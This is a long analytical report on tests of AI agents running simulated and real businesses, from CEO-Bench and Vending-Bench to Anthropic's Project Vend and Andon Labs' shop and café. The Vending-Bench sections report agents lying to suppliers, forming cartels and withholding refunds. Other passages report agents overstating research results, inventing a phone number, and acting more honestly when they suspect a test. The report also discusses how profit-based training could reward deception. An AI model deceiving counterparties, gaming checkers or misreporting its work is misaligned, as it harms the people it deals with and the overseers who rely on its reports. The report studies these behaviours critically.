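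OpenAI and Google have published data on how their agents do at employees' real tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with horizons estimated from benchmark scores, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. For the same models, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed constant, the horizon on real work would reach today's benchmark-based horizon in about a year and a half. The gap would be serious if it were growing, and Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted.

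Naam's figures need some caution because, as he notes, the benchmark horizons are reconstructed from a general index of model scores and some of the tasks that employees assigned may have been impossible. For the leading models in September, he gives a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. Yet Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. With b set to 1 in the formula above, an agent with an 80% success rate on 12-minute tasks would complete only about 21% of three-hour tasks. The two figures may describe slightly different months or tasks. If both are roughly right, though, success falls only slowly as real tasks get longer, so the agents must be failing many short tasks for reasons largely unrelated to length.

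Difficulty of checking also doesn't explain everything. In the same data, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on a training run, but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a finished model), even though programming is supposed to be the field where practice is easy. The general claim that AI is good at what can be verified doesn't predict this result, and anyone asking whether an agent can run a company should expect similar surprises.

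In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how fast its effects appear.

METR's November update included tasks chosen to test this kind of judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. In another, they rated philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below" it. Even if none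 of the tests were useful, the models' work improved in a year. The gap between their performance on quickly checked tasks and slow ones can still grow if they improve faster on the quickly checked ones.

### What happens when agents do research

The closest thing to a direct test of transfer is Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), which tested whether two models could invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently devised and the models had never seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

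This bears on transfer because the agents had ample feedback from running experiments and measuring the results. Their training had also included a lot of programming, so they could presumably build what they thought of. They were more likely weak at deciding what to try, which a founder has to do with far worse feedback. The overstatement is also a bad sign for any investor who would rely on an agent's monthly report.

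But it was a single invention, and most human researchers wouldn't have made it either. Epoch also tried two newer models, which did better but still didn't fully solve the task. The human method was already in their training data, so nobody can say how much of their improvement came from better judgement. A test that depends on an unknown discovery works only until that discovery gets into the training data, and then a new test needs a different discovery.

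Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided that problem by using two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. We would expect competent engineering and unacceptable research if practice on programming improved programming and not much else. However, two questions are a very small sample, and researchers who have spent months on a problem may judge a different approach too harshly.

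Research with an unclear goal may be harder still. On the September panel, O'Neill distinguished research that improves a number from research that changes the goal. His example of the second kind was the decision by Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on language models, to train a model to predict the next word of ordinary text while DeepMind was pursuing intelligence through games. No score would have shown that the switch was a good idea. Many good companies began similarly, with a founder selling something customers hadn't asked for.

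### More code, few more customers

A third study is weaker evidence about transfer than it first appears. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At those rates, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

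The AI may have written a lot of code that wasn't worth releasing, which would be a failure of judgement. Or AI may not have sped up the jobs people still had to do: reviewing the code, testing it, agreeing on what to ship and explaining it to users. Schulman similarly said of his own field that a model can write far more code than a person without making anyone 100 times more productive. Users also have only so much time for new software, so total downloads might hardly change even if every developer became twice as good overnight.

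The study is good evidence about what a company needs, but only weak evidence about what AI can learn. An agent that already has excellent programming skills can release many apps, but to build a billion-dollar company it has to win customers from other products, many of them also made with AI.

### How a pass mark hides progress

Epoch's test and the Kirgis study both end in roughly a "not good enough" verdict, which can stay the same for years while the work steadily improves. One AI safety researcher showed how this can happen by giving the same job to 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, three times each.

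The job was to reproduce an experiment from the 2018 paper *AI Safety via Debate*. A small neural network, the judge, learns to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. Two debaters then take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the judge picks a winner. The debaters choose their pixels by searching through possible continuations of the game, as a chess program does. The researcher listed 14 requirements that a correct version had to meet and counted how many each attempt met.

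The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, so pass-or-fail scoring made the ability seem to appear all at once. GPT-4 Turbo filled the hard parts with placeholders. One of o1's three attempts contained a real search and debate. The versions by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but had small errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the liar help the honest debater. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

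Some arithmetic shows why the jump looks so sudden. If a model meets each of 14 requirements independently with probability r, it meets all of them with probability r^14:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 4% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 49% |
| 98% | 75% |

In 2023 the job would also have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning, because every attempt was so bad that a checker could hardly have told them apart. Once models could produce partial versions, a checker could use the same list of requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones. Some tasks that now seem impossible to verify may become verifiable in the same way. O'Neill described a similar shift during training, where a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, and only the average over many tasks looks smooth.

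This is a good reason not to treat today's failed AI businesses as proof that agents are making no progress, but the evidence is limited. The researcher could write the list only because the right answer had been known since 2018, and the models may well have read the paper. Nobody has a list of requirements for a company that doesn't exist yet. The chance of meeting every requirement also falls as the number of requirements grows. If a company had 100 requirements and an agent met each with 95% reliability, it would meet them all about 0.6% of the time. Real companies survive many mistakes, so the agent's odds would be better than that, but it could improve for years and still rarely succeed.

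### Learning from the first customers

Patel's forecast and Reed's objection both depend on whether an AI can learn a job while doing it. If it can, then skills from mathematics and code only have to be enough for the first few months, and it can learn the rest from its customers. Current methods do this badly. On the September panel, O'Neill said that a model repeatedly updated for a single firm's work begins to lose general abilities after some hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning changes the model very little, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge. Millidge says there is a basic tension between learning new things and retaining old ones, and that this is why developers still train a new base model from time to time.

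An agent can get around part of this problem by keeping notes. For example, it can write down that a supplier delivers late and read the note before placing the next order. It is much less clear whether notes are enough for skills that are hard to put into words, such as telling a polite refusal from a real maybe.

When an agent eventually runs a business well, outsiders will have trouble telling whether its skill carried over from other tasks or came from practice at running businesses. Toner had this problem with Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. She couldn't tell from what OpenAI had published whether the product was good because training on mathematics and code had carried over to a new field, or because OpenAI had found a way to train it on web research at scale. To prove transfer, a laboratory would have to disclose that its model had never practised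 on a business, real or simulated, and laboratories have little commercial reason to leave such practice out of training.

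## How do AI agents do when they run a simulated company?

An AI agent can run a simulated company through a year of business in hours or days, because a developer has written a program that calculates how customers, suppliers and competitors respond to each decision. If the simulated company goes bankrupt, nobody loses a job or a deposit. The developer can also restore the exact starting situation and try again, which is impossible with a real business. Patel considers this ability essential for training.

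Simulation makes practice far cheaper and faster. In one simulator, a run of 500 simulated days with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $153 in API fees to OpenAI for using the model. A million such runs would cost $153 million, compared with the trillion dollars estimated earlier for a million real companies. If each run took a real day, a thousand rounds of training would take less than three years instead of 7,000. But the agent would be learning the simulator's rules, which are its designers' theory of how business works.

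### CEO-Bench, a 500-day software start-up

That simulator is CEO-Bench, which Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) of Princeton University published in June. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the company's cash after 500 simulated days. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run ends.

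The agent has 34 tools, which it uses by writing and running Python programs. It can set prices and usage limits, buy advertising, pay for product development, add server capacity, fund customer support, negotiate with large clients and post on social media. It can also search a database with 19 tables of records such as orders, cancellations and support tickets. It works a week at a time and can take any number of actions within each week. At the start of the next week, the testing software wipes the record of what the agent did and why, except for a memory file that the agent writes itself.

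The simulator models individual customers in 26 groups. Each customer has a budget and a minimum quality they will accept at each price. The agent never sees these numbers, how satisfied customers are, or when the competitor will act. It has to infer them from sales, cancellations and complaints, and it must pay for market research to discover some of the groups. Meanwhile, customers grow more demanding, the economy moves through booms and slumps, and the official economic figures arrive late.

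### What happens after a price rise

Suppose NovaMind has 10,000 customers paying $25 a month, which brings in $250,000. Each month 1,000 customers leave and 1,000 join. On day 100, the agent raises the price to $30. (The numbers in this example are made up, but the chain of effects comes from the simulator's equations.)

At first nothing happens, because customers reconsider only when their 30-day bill comes due. On that day the simulator works out, for every plan on offer,

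surplus = quality the customer perceives − quality the customer requires at that price

The higher price raises the second term. Each customer takes the acceptable plan with the largest surplus, or cancels if no plan is acceptable. If the number of customers falls to 8,500 over the next month, they pay $255,000 in total, so the price rise looks like a success.

The remaining customers are less happy, though. Satisfaction in the simulator is a moving average of the surplus, so it falls gradually. Less satisfied customers open more support tickets, and unresolved tickets lower the quality they perceive. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation a little every day, each cancellation damages it further, and the damage spreads to related groups. The simulator multiplies the expected number of new customers by reputation, so the same advertising brings in fewer people. If 700 join each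 month instead of 1,000, and a tenth of the existing customers still leave, revenue drops to $250,500 in the second month and $246,450 in the third, and keeps falling toward $210,000.

By then the competitor may have launched something better or the economy may have turned, and the agent can't tell from its accounts whether the price rise, the competitor or the economy did the harm. A researcher could find out by replaying the run without the price rise. Chen and colleagues gave each part of the simulator its own random-number generator, so that, for example, buying more advertising doesn't change which new groups market research will find.

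### Most models lose money

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table shows six of them and a simple program that follows fixed rules.

| Player | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
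| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |

The other ten models also failed to finish any run with more than the $1 million they started with. Grok 4.20 lasted 36 days on average. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through a run, but its best completed run ended with almost nothing.

Ranking models by their best run overstates how well erratic models perform. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs, so its average final cash was about $3.8 million. Fable 5's bankruptcy may not have been a commercial failure. The researchers' blog post, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), says that one of Fable 5's runs stopped because of a refusal, and that some requests in the other two went to Opus 4.8 instead. The published averages imply that only one of the three runs ended early, on day 385, so the run that stopped because of a refusal is probably the one the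 paper counts as a bankruptcy.

Most of the models could use the tools and search the database, but they failed to keep a strategy going. Opus 4.7 soon settled into cutting spending, waiting and protecting its cash. Three of the weakest models, including Grok 4.20, put less of their advertising money into the best channel for each customer group than random guessing would have. Their early cash forecasts were also much worse than those of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Improvements are harder for the competitor to copy when development spending is aimed at particular customer groups. Fable 5 aimed 88% of its development spending this way, while Grok 4.20 aimed 11%.

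The rule-based program had advantages over the agents it beat. It sets three fixed prices, targets a single customer group and spends $6,000 a day on product development and $750 on advertising for that group. Chen and colleagues chose this strategy after trying 24 versions on the same random seed (the number that determines the simulated world's chance events) that they used for the models. The program also advertises in the channel that ranks best in the simulator's own table, which the agents can't see. A model that could play the game 24 times and keep its best strategy might well have won. Still, the program shows that a simple strategy could earn over $14 million, and none of the agents found one as good.

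Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a near-perfect player could finish with $2.2 billion, so Fable 5's best run reached about 0.6% of that amount. They calculated the cash NovaMind would have left if it won and kept every customer group, then multiplied it by 0.49 to allow for delays, lost customers and hard bargaining. If the estimate is roughly right, an agent could build a simulated billion-dollar company in 500 days.

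Even so, the company that ends with the most cash isn't necessarily the most valuable. In its best run, Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of the simulation, and GPT-5.6 Sol had lost all of its customers by day 420. A buyer would have paid little more for either company than the cash it held. Fable 5 kept its customers until the final week, but on day 469 it forecast that its weekly operations spending would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 by the end. Cutting spending that far made sense because the simulation ended on day 500, but it would be reckless for a company that had to keep operating.

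The surrounding software also affected the results. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took far fewer steps per simulated day and earned less with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, than with the researchers' own minimal tools. When the researchers shortened the game to 50 days, no model made a profit. They take this as evidence that models are weak even at short-term goals. The evidence would be stronger if they had shown that some strategy can make a profit in 50 days, since NovaMind has to pay for customers and development before it earns anything.

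### Vending-Bench 2, a year with one machine

*Vending-Bench 2* tests a much smaller business. It was made by Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run both simulated and real shops. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. Over a simulated year, it finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on factors including price, weather and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent can't pay for more than ten days in a row. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

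*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which the models' main problem was staying on task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot its orders or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. Running out of memory didn't seem to cause these failures. The second version added suppliers that overcharge or switch the goods, late deliveries, trusted suppliers that go bankrupt, and customers who demand refunds.

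The best models now get through the whole simulated year without failing. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. Each average comes from only five or six runs, and results vary between runs. Andon Labs reports ±$1,074 for Astra and ±$2,094 for Opus 5, so Opus 5's $245 lead over the older Opus 4.7 means very little.

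The score also excludes the cost of running the agent. A simulated year costs $810 in API fees with Astra, $476 with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees would shrink Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

Andon Labs found that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and are good at getting low prices, either by bargaining hard with suppliers or by finding better suppliers. A lot of the bad behaviour happens during that bargaining.

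### Lies, cartels and refunds

Under the agent's instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. Many models lie to suppliers to increase it. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had requested and been refused. The rival matched the invented price. In another run, it reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and presented the results as its old supplier's prices. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, and it also kept goods it hadn't been charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments.

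(Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.)

Other problems appear when models compete. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July game between Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, a betrayal that led Reece (2026) to advise against making an AI the chief executive yet. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol complained to "management" and asked for Opus 5 to be fined.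 Management was an email address that sent everyone the same noncommittal reply and never intervened.

Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. At one point it identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but it later proposed similar arrangements. It paid customers just $8.54 in refunds over six games.

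Earlier Claude models had done much the same. Futurism reported that one of them organised a cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

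Newer models don't always behave worse, though. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, although it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than earlier models and showed none of their deception, but also made less money. Honesty doesn't necessarily reduce earnings, since GPT-6 Astra never lied and has the highest score of all.

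The Arena's set-up encourages ruthlessness. *Andon Labs*, a page summarising one of Anthropic's safety reports, says that one version of the instructions threatened to shut down the less profitable agents. A company that gives an agent a sales target and nobody to consult is setting up something similar. One could excuse the models' bluffing as part of a game, like bluffing in poker, but the company's suppliers won't know that they are in a game.

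### If profit were the training score

Training a model on its Vending-Bench balance would reward some of this conduct. Suppose an agent sells 3,000 sodas a year, so the lie that saved 35 cents a can is worth $1,050. In a group of 16 otherwise identical attempts, the agent tells the lie in four. GRPO, the training method described earlier, gives each lying attempt an advantage of +1.73 and each honest one −0.58. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, a lie worth $10 would get the same advantage.

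In real attempts, balances vary by a thousand dollars or more for reasons unrelated to lying, so it would take many attempts for the benefit of lying to stand out, but training uses hundreds of thousands.

The developer could penalize each lie. Since the simulator keeps every email and invoice, a checker could easily compare the price an agent quotes with the price it paid. But Fable 5 told one supplier only that it had "a competing distributor quoting lower", which gives the checker no figure to compare. An agent trained against the checker might learn to be vague instead of honest, another example of Goodhart's law.

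Astra's result is encouraging because it shows that a model can get the top score without lying. But GPT-6 Sol lied and earned 93% as much, and a developer can't tell from the two balances alone which model was honest. To find out, the developer has to read the emails or pay for a checker to do it.

### Would the same agent succeed in a real business?

A high score is good evidence that a model can keep track of a business through thousands of steps, which few models could do reliably in early 2025. On CEO-Bench, a high score also takes skill at analysing data. For example, Opus 4.8 estimated which customers were about to leave by looking at who had kept paying, as a competent analyst would.

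It's much less clear that a model with a high score would be good at running a real company. Chen and colleagues took many of their rules from published research, including a 1978 economic model of how buyers weigh quality against price, but they don't compare NovaMind's results with any real firm's, or the models' results with human managers'. Andon Labs based the problems in Vending-Bench 2 on its experience with real vending machines, which makes them realistic but doesn't show that models that handle them in the simulator would also handle them in a real business.

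If both simulators measured general business ability, they should at least rank the same models in roughly the same order.

| Model | CEO-Bench, best run | Vending-Bench 2, average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | About $5,700 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | $10,937 |
| GLM-5.2 | $54,000 | $8,314 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | $7,524 |

Two models rank differently on CEO-Bench and Vending-Bench. Fable 5 is first on one and last on the other, while Opus 4.8 easily beat Opus 4.7 on CEO-Bench but did worse than it on Vending-Bench. The other four models come in almost the same order on both, so the simulators may well have something in common, but one of them had only three runs per model, which is too few to be sure.

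CEO-Bench also used a single random seed for every run, so its results may partly reflect which strategies suit that one version of the market. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by testing 12 models on three seeds each. Each agent runs a start-up for one simulated year, managing its employees and choosing which contracts to take, and some clients act in bad faith. Only three models consistently ended with more than the $200,000 they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with the most on average, $1.27 million, while GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million at an eleventh of the computing cost.

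The simulated people are another weak point. Vending-Bench uses a language model to play the suppliers, and Chen and colleagues object that such a supplier can reward promises no real one would believe. The supplier that matched Opus 5.5's invented price may be an example, although real salespeople fall for fake quotes too. CEO-Bench avoids this by using fixed rules for almost everything, but those rules are simpler than real human behavior. Its competitor only raises the quality that customers expect, and never starts a price war or hires away NovaMind's engineers. Weakening this competitor generally made the game easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and removing it made the game much easier. A model's score therefore depends heavily on a part of the simulator that the designers could have written differently.

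A model may also have read about the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled from the published paper how the simulator calculates demand. Despite this advantage, it finished twelfth. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions, and it placed orders too small to get wholesale prices. Its suspicions were partly right, since the designers had included those problems on purpose. Its low score may therefore reflect its suspicion more than its commercial ability.

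A model could also behave better than usual if it suspects it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a different kind of task, one that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. These results are tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on one task, but they are a reason not to assume that a model which is honest with simulated suppliers will be honest with real ones.

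Chen and colleagues acknowledge the limits of CEO-Bench that matter most for the billion-dollar test. They found no reliable way to judge an agent's ideas for changing a product, so NovaMind's product is represented by a quality score that rises when the agent spends money on it. They also left out legal compliance, security and fundraising to keep the runs affordable. An agent can therefore score very well on CEO-Bench without inventing anything or persuading any investors, though Fridman's test requires an invention and most billion-dollar valuations come from investors.

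Six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made money in most of its Vending-Bench simulations, Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stated that none of the company's real vending agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. This gap appeared even though Vending-Bench should match reality more closely, since vending machines need no inventions or investors.

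## What have tests with real customers and real money found?

In published tests outside simulators, AI agents have put an app in Apple's App Store, run shops and a café, traded cryptocurrency, and billed strangers for work the agents never did. A few made a small profit, but most lost money. These tests are slow and expensive, so researchers usually run each one only a few times, and sometimes only once.

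Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. In an open-world evaluation, an agent does a long, messy task in the real world, and people study a few runs closely instead of averaging a score over hundreds.

Part of their case is about cost. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 on computing to have a team of Claude agents write a C compiler, which translates code in the C language into instructions a computer can run. A benchmark with 500 tasks of that size would cost about $10 million per model.

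They also want to measure the best an agent can do with enough money and a little help, rather than its average performance, which takes many attempts to find. A government that wants early warning of a new ability needs to know that upper limit. When there are only a few runs, a person can step in if the agent meets an irrelevant obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, which nobody could do across hundreds of tasks.

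Their survey covers ten tests from February 2025 to March 2026, including these five:

| Test | Length | Cost | What the agents achieved | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, a group of agents with open-ended goals | Months | About $50,000 a year | Built word games, started a newsletter | Invented facts, went round in circles |
| Web browser written by hundreds of agents | 1 week | $10,000 to $50,000 | Displayed simple real websites | Far from a finished product |
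| C compiler | 2 weeks | About $20,000 | Compiled the Linux kernel | At about 100,000 lines, repairs began to break other features |
| Copy of the web framework Next.js | About 1 week | About $1,100 | Covered 94% of its functions | Existing software and tests did much of the work |
| Tuning the training of a small language model | Days | Under $100 | Cut training time by 11% in two days | No way to reason about why a change worked |

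The costs were not clearly related to how hard the tasks were. Kapoor and colleagues also found that almost every test lacked something readers need to judge it: a clear statement of which ability it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or costs reported alongside the results.

### Publishing an iPhone app

To fill those gaps, the group started a series of tests called CRUX. In the first, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. The researchers were mainly interested in the paperwork. Apple requires security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy on a public web page and several questionnaires, and its reviewers examine each app before release. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running on OpenClaw, with a virtual Mac, an email address and a developer account.

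An AI agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, complete the forms and submit everything to Apple, which approved the app ten days later. The test cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking every few minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed these checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. At $35 an hour, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

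People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it.

The logs also show that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. The researchers had told it that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they think this may have encouraged it to invent the number. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has visible formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so getting into the App Store is weak evidence of quality.

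Even so, a single success was useful to Apple, which the researchers warned four weeks before publishing. Setting up the agent took about eight hours of work and $50 in computing. A spammer could do this setup once and then submit thousands of apps.

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for anyone reporting such a test. Researchers should say which ability they are measuring and what a success would imply. They should record when, why and how people helped, publish the agent's logs, and use a second agent to watch for problems as they happen. They should also rehearse the test and report its cost. The first recommendation matters because people may judge the same result by different standards. People argued over Carlini's compiler because some compared it with what AI could do a year earlier, while others compared it with what a good compiler engineer would produce. They could have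 the same argument about Fridman's test, since he never said how good the company has to be.

The group planned further tests on AI research, AI governance, complex software and physical tasks. Kirgis has since led the study described earlier, in which the original researchers rejected agents' answers to two unpublished research questions. It too relied on very few tasks and expert judges, but this time the agents failed.

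### The shop in Anthropic's lunchroom

The best-documented real business run by an agent is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It began as a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month under the name Claudius. It chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

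Claudius lost money. When a customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It sold cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal that had become an office joke, for less than it paid for them. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius announced it would end the discount codes but was offering them again within days.

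At the end of March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, then claimed it would deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic never found out what caused this.

The second phase, described in Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), went better. In the months to December, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, the business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic had given Claudius software for tracking customers, a display of what each item had cost, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. It also made Claudius follow a procedure and check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic concludes that "bureaucracy matters" and ranks this requirement among the most effective changes.

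Adding a boss for Claudius was less successful. Anthropic created a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and make Claudius less generous. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence". Cash was also unreliable with numbers. One of its messages gives a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a gap of $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too small. Anthropic suspects that the business may have made money in spite of Cash. The two agents used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses, which is the problem Catalini warned about when one AI checks another.

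It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the newer models. Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions over the same months, and the employees who were the shop's customers had grown tired of haggling. Anthropic could have made a fair comparison by putting Sonnet 3.7 back in charge of the improved shop for a few weeks.

The agents also remained easy to fool. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them a 1958 law forbids such contracts. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the fridge, well below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, they talked it into giving away its stock. Anthropic says the agents still needed a lot of human support, both to move goods and to get the agents out of situations like these.

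### A boutique and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in an expensive part of San Francisco, and put an agent called Luna in charge. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as Project Vend's third phase. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and instructions to make a profit. It advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired employees. Luna said it could be profitable within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

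Luna decides what to sell and at what price. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) found tote bags, word games and books about AI on the shelves. A visit by the news site SFGate suggested that the shop was struggling by September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summed up SFGate's article as "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast". One visit can't establish how a shop is doing, but three months had passed by then.

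In August Luna became known for the dismissal of an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended the dismissal, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Most human managers would also have dismissed the employee, probably sooner. But Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written, as Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*.

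Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026, managed by Mona, an agent that ran on Google's Gemini. People make the coffee and get their instructions from Mona over Slack. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised jobs, got a permit for outdoor tables and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it failed to order bread, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed Mona's limited memory. Once an old order drops out of the text that the model can process, Mona can no longer take it into account.

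After about a month, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. According to Landymore's headline, the agent was driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Both assessments were based on the café's first few weeks, when set-up costs are high and news coverage draws curious visitors.

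By November, customers' curiosity seems to have worn off. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that customers make fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the model equal or exceed what they spend. The café had less than $5,000 of its budget left in May, so Andon Labs has presumably put in more money since.

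Many cafés and boutiques close in their first year, so a human owner might also have failed in the same two premises. The mistakes are better evidence about AI than the losses, because a human manager of ordinary ability wouldn't forget an order of 3,000 gloves placed the week before.

### Three days to make a profit

On December 5, 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test much closer to what Suleyman had proposed. Agents chose their own business ideas and tried to earn as much as possible. The benchmark lists 15 online businesses, five for each of three models, and all of them lost money.

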